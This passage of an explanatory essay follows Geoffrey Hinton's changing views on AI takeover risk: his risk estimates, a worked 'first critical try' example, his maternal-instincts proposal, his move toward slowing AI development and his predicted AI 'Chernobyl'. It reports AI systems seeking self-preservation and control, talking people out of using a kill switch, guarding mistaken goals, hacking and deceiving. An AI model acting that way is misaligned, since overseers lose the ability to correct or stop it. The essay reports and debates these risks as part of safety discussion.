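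Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of failure on the first critical try starts at 80 per cent, and people get five survivable trials beforehand. If each trial removes a quarter of the remaining risk, about 19 per cent is left (0.8 × 0.75⁵). If each removes only a tenth, about 47 per cent is left (0.8 × 0.9⁵), and people would need fourteen trials to get the risk down to 19 per cent. Both sides can agree that people learn something from each trial, but they disagree about how well the lessons transfer to AI that could take over.

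To add Yudkowsky's worry to the same example, suppose that 30 of the original 80 percentage points come from faults that appear only in AI able to take over. Five good trials then leave about 42 per cent, and further trials on weaker systems can never bring the total below 30. People would have to foresee those faults or find a way to produce them early.

The example also shows why Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky isn't reassuring. Someone can expect people to learn a lot and still expect a large risk to remain, and a 19 per cent chance of losing control of the future would be appalling.

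## Does Hinton himself still think there is no room for error?

Hinton still thinks there is no room for error if the error is an AI takeover. He put the point more strongly in October 2026, when he said people would get no second chance. But in November he also predicted an AI disaster that people could recover from, and hoped it would make governments act. His advice has changed more than his warning. In 2023 he thought a pause in AI development was unrealistic, but by late 2026 he was backing calls to slow down.

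### His estimates of the danger

In December 2024, Hinton told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within three decades. He had previously said 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*. "We've never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves before," he said, much as he had told Pelley. He could think of only one example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother.

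The question about control strengthens Hinton's 2023 warning. If AI is dangerous because it is more intelligent than the people in charge of it, experience may not help much, and the problem gets worse as AI improves. A danger that came only from AI being new should fade as people get used to it.

In April 2025, Hinton compared humanity to someone with a "really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up (CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). This leaves a little more room for error than his 2023 line, because the cub's owner has time to train it or give it away. But a cub's good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave as an adult.

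In the same interview, he put the chance of AI eventually taking control at 10 to 20 per cent. He had given the BBC the same range for human extinction within a set period, but this time he set no deadline, and people might survive a takeover. Hinton probably did not mean the figures precisely enough to imply that takeover almost always leads to extinction. According to TechSpot, he called the takeover figure "just a wild guess".

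*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a campaigning book's website, quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that he thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent". He explained that he usually gave 10 to 20 percent to allow for the opinions of people who thought the risk was lower. The figure he usually gave therefore understates how worried he was.

Hinton has since become vaguer. "We're all just making guesses," he told Zhao in a December 2025 interview (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He called people crazy if they were very confident of either a good or a bad outcome. By September 2026, he would say only that the risk was well above 1 per cent and well below 99 (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). That range is too wide to tell whether he thinks the danger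 is growing.

### Maternal instincts

Hinton told Pelley that he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he proposed an approach that might lead to a good outcome. He said developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became much smarter than them.

Hinton's account of subgoals leads him to expect AI agents to try to stay alive and gain control. Technology companies hope to keep such systems submissive. Egan quotes him in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* as saying "That's not going to work." He thinks much smarter systems would find ways around any restriction. He told Zhao that a kill switch wouldn't help either, because the AI would talk people out of using it. He concludes that people have to make AI that doesn't want to take over if they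 can't stop it from doing so.

Hinton returns to the comparison with a mother and baby. A baby gets its way because evolution made its mother unable to bear the sound of crying, gave her hormones that reward kindness, and made her genuinely care. Hinton thinks a caring AI would stay that way even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off because they know the child would suffer.

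The main weakness is that nobody knows how to do this, and Hinton admitted at the conference that he didn't either. Evolution is also an awkward example for someone who thinks people can't afford a mistake, because it produced maternal care over an enormous number of generations, in which many babies died and the species survived. Developers would need the instinct to work in the first AI able to take over. So Hinton is suggesting how people might survive the first critical try, but they would still have to get it right.

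Another problem with the argument about rewriting code is that a system with a slightly wrong goal would protect that goal for the same reason a caring system would protect its goal of caring about people. And Hinton claims only that "most" AI mothers would want to keep their instincts. He told Zhao that other AI mothers would have to control a rogue one, which could work if no single system were far ahead of the rest and the others didn't join it.

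Two other speakers at the conference disagreed with him. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of his, called his idea "the wrong way to frame it" and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI. Hinton could accept Li's objection, which is about what people ought to want, and still think the alternative is worse. He expects the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea too, because "we're the babies".

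He also suggested to Zhao that each country could set up an institute with access to its own most advanced AI. The institutes would test ways of making the AI not want to take over, and share the methods that worked without revealing how the AI was built. Hinton thinks governments would cooperate because none of them wants AI to take over.

Hinton told Zhao that for a while he couldn't see a good scenario, but now he could. This is the clearest softening of what he said in 2023, though a good scenario is far from a guarantee. He was still arguing for it in September 2026, when he complained that the main concern of current systems was "to achieve whatever goal you give them" rather than people's well-being, according to Ma.

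### "Lots and lots of bets"

In late May 2026, at the Sana AI Summit in New York, Hinton said that if he were interested in the future of humanity, he might try "lots and lots of bets" in the hope of developing "better beings". If he instead had stock options and wanted to make a trillion dollars quickly, he said, he would "just build a huge computer and get on with it" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*).

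Hinton again argued from evolution. He said that competition between warring groups had made people loyal to their own tribe and "extremely nasty" to others. Companies are now competing to make the smartest AI, and he expects that to produce beings that aren't nice to people. He said developers could instead try many approaches and look for one that produces AI that cares. They should also choose its training data more carefully, since nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

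Making lots of bets is sensible only if some can fail without disaster. The approach fits Hinton's 2023 line if people place the bets while AI is still too weak to take over, as in his 2024 advice to experiment on systems slightly less smart than people. If the bets are on systems that could each take over alone, making more of them increases the danger, because a single bad system would be enough for a takeover. Hinton didn't specify which kind of bet he meant.

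Gary Marcus objected that researchers working on language models "are NOT creating beings" but "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That seems to give the objection too much weight, because a system that hacks and deceives could be dangerous whether or not it is a being. The objection is a bigger problem for the maternal proposal, since a system that had only learned to write like a loving mother might not act like one.

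### Slowing down

In March 2023, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing advanced AI. Hinton didn't sign, and in May he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023). He argued that China would not stop if the United States did. He wanted developers to carry on but put comparable resources into making AI safe.

IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* reports a fuller explanation he gave in Toronto in February 2024. He said slowing down was "not feasible" because there was too much money to be made by going fast. He cited OpenAI, where he thought profit had won even though the situation had favoured safety. He also said slowing down was "not the main point", and that the main point was to work out how to make AI benevolent. The regulation he most wanted was a ban on releasing large models openly, which he compared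 to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. In April 2025, he was still asking mainly for more safety research, and told CBS News that companies should give it about a third of their computing power. CBS asked the companies how much they gave it, and none provided a number.

By September 2026, Hinton had changed his mind about slowing down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must improve AI more slowly. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside the companies, then having leading companies in democratic countries agree on how fast to advance, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments. According to Wood, Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible. Hinton said nobody knew whether people could control AI smarter than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build it before finding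 out.

On 13 October, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked in an open letter for an international body to oversee AI containment. Constantin reports that the body would set standards for containing models that can hack, and record containment failures. Recording failures would help only if people survive them and learn from them, so their proposal assumes there is room for some errors.

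The following month, he questioned Anthropic's argument that it should keep going in case China gets there first, although in 2023 China had been one of his own reasons for thinking a pause unrealistic. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, places him firmly in what she calls the "slow it down, fast" camp.

The change is smaller than it looks, because slowing down is not the same as stopping, and Hinton still thinks the main task is to make AI that doesn't want to take over. But he now thinks people have less time to do it. In March 2023, he thought general-purpose AI might take up to 20 years. In October 2026, he told *The Guardian* that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. The head of a leading AI company was also now asking to slow down, which makes the idea somewhat less unrealistic.

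### The AI "Chernobyl"

In another interview, published by *The Guardian* on 3 November 2026, Hinton predicted an AI disaster comparable to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026). His example was an AI-powered attack on energy systems that causes a "massive brownout" and brings down power grids or the world financial system for a long time. AI might do this by itself or under the direction of criminals or hostile governments.

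"We could recover from it," Hinton said, and he hoped it would make world leaders other than Donald Trump "sit up and take notice".

When Pelley asked why people couldn't afford a mistake, Hinton answered that AI might take over. A long blackout would kill people, but humanity could recover from it, whereas it might not survive a takeover. Hinton can therefore expect a blackout, and hope that some good comes of it, while still saying that humanity can't afford a takeover. These views are contradictory only if "we can't afford to get it wrong" forbids every serious failure.

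It is less certain whether a disaster would teach people the right lesson. If criminals used AI to attack a power grid, governments might respond by protecting power grids and punishing criminals, which would do little to show how to build AI that doesn't try to take control. There have already been warnings. Constantin reports that in October Hinton told *The Guardian* that rogue agents communicating with one another had seemed far-fetched only a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". If those incidents haven't persuaded governments to do enough, a larger one might, but Hinton says only that it "may be enough". He also gives a date for his prediction, and his record with dates is poor.

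In the same interview, he suggested that humanity might have been "better off never developing" AI, but denied being a "doomer". This is gloomier than what he told Pelley, when he had no regrets about his work, and closer to what he told Zhao in December 2025. He told Zhao he felt no guilt, because he would do the same again with the knowledge he had at the time. But he regretted that AI was arriving faster than expected and might not leave enough time to learn to live with it.

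A week after the interview appeared, Hinton hosted the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, where the lecturer, Paul Christiano, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He compared a person supervising it to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". His maternal proposal also puts a child in charge of an adult, but he finds that arrangement hopeful because the adult cares about the child. He doesn't think developers are doing nearly enough to make sure that AI will care about people.

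When Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him later that month whether AI might exterminate humanity, he said there was "a significant chance of that". He added that people still had "a lot of things we could do" to prevent it.
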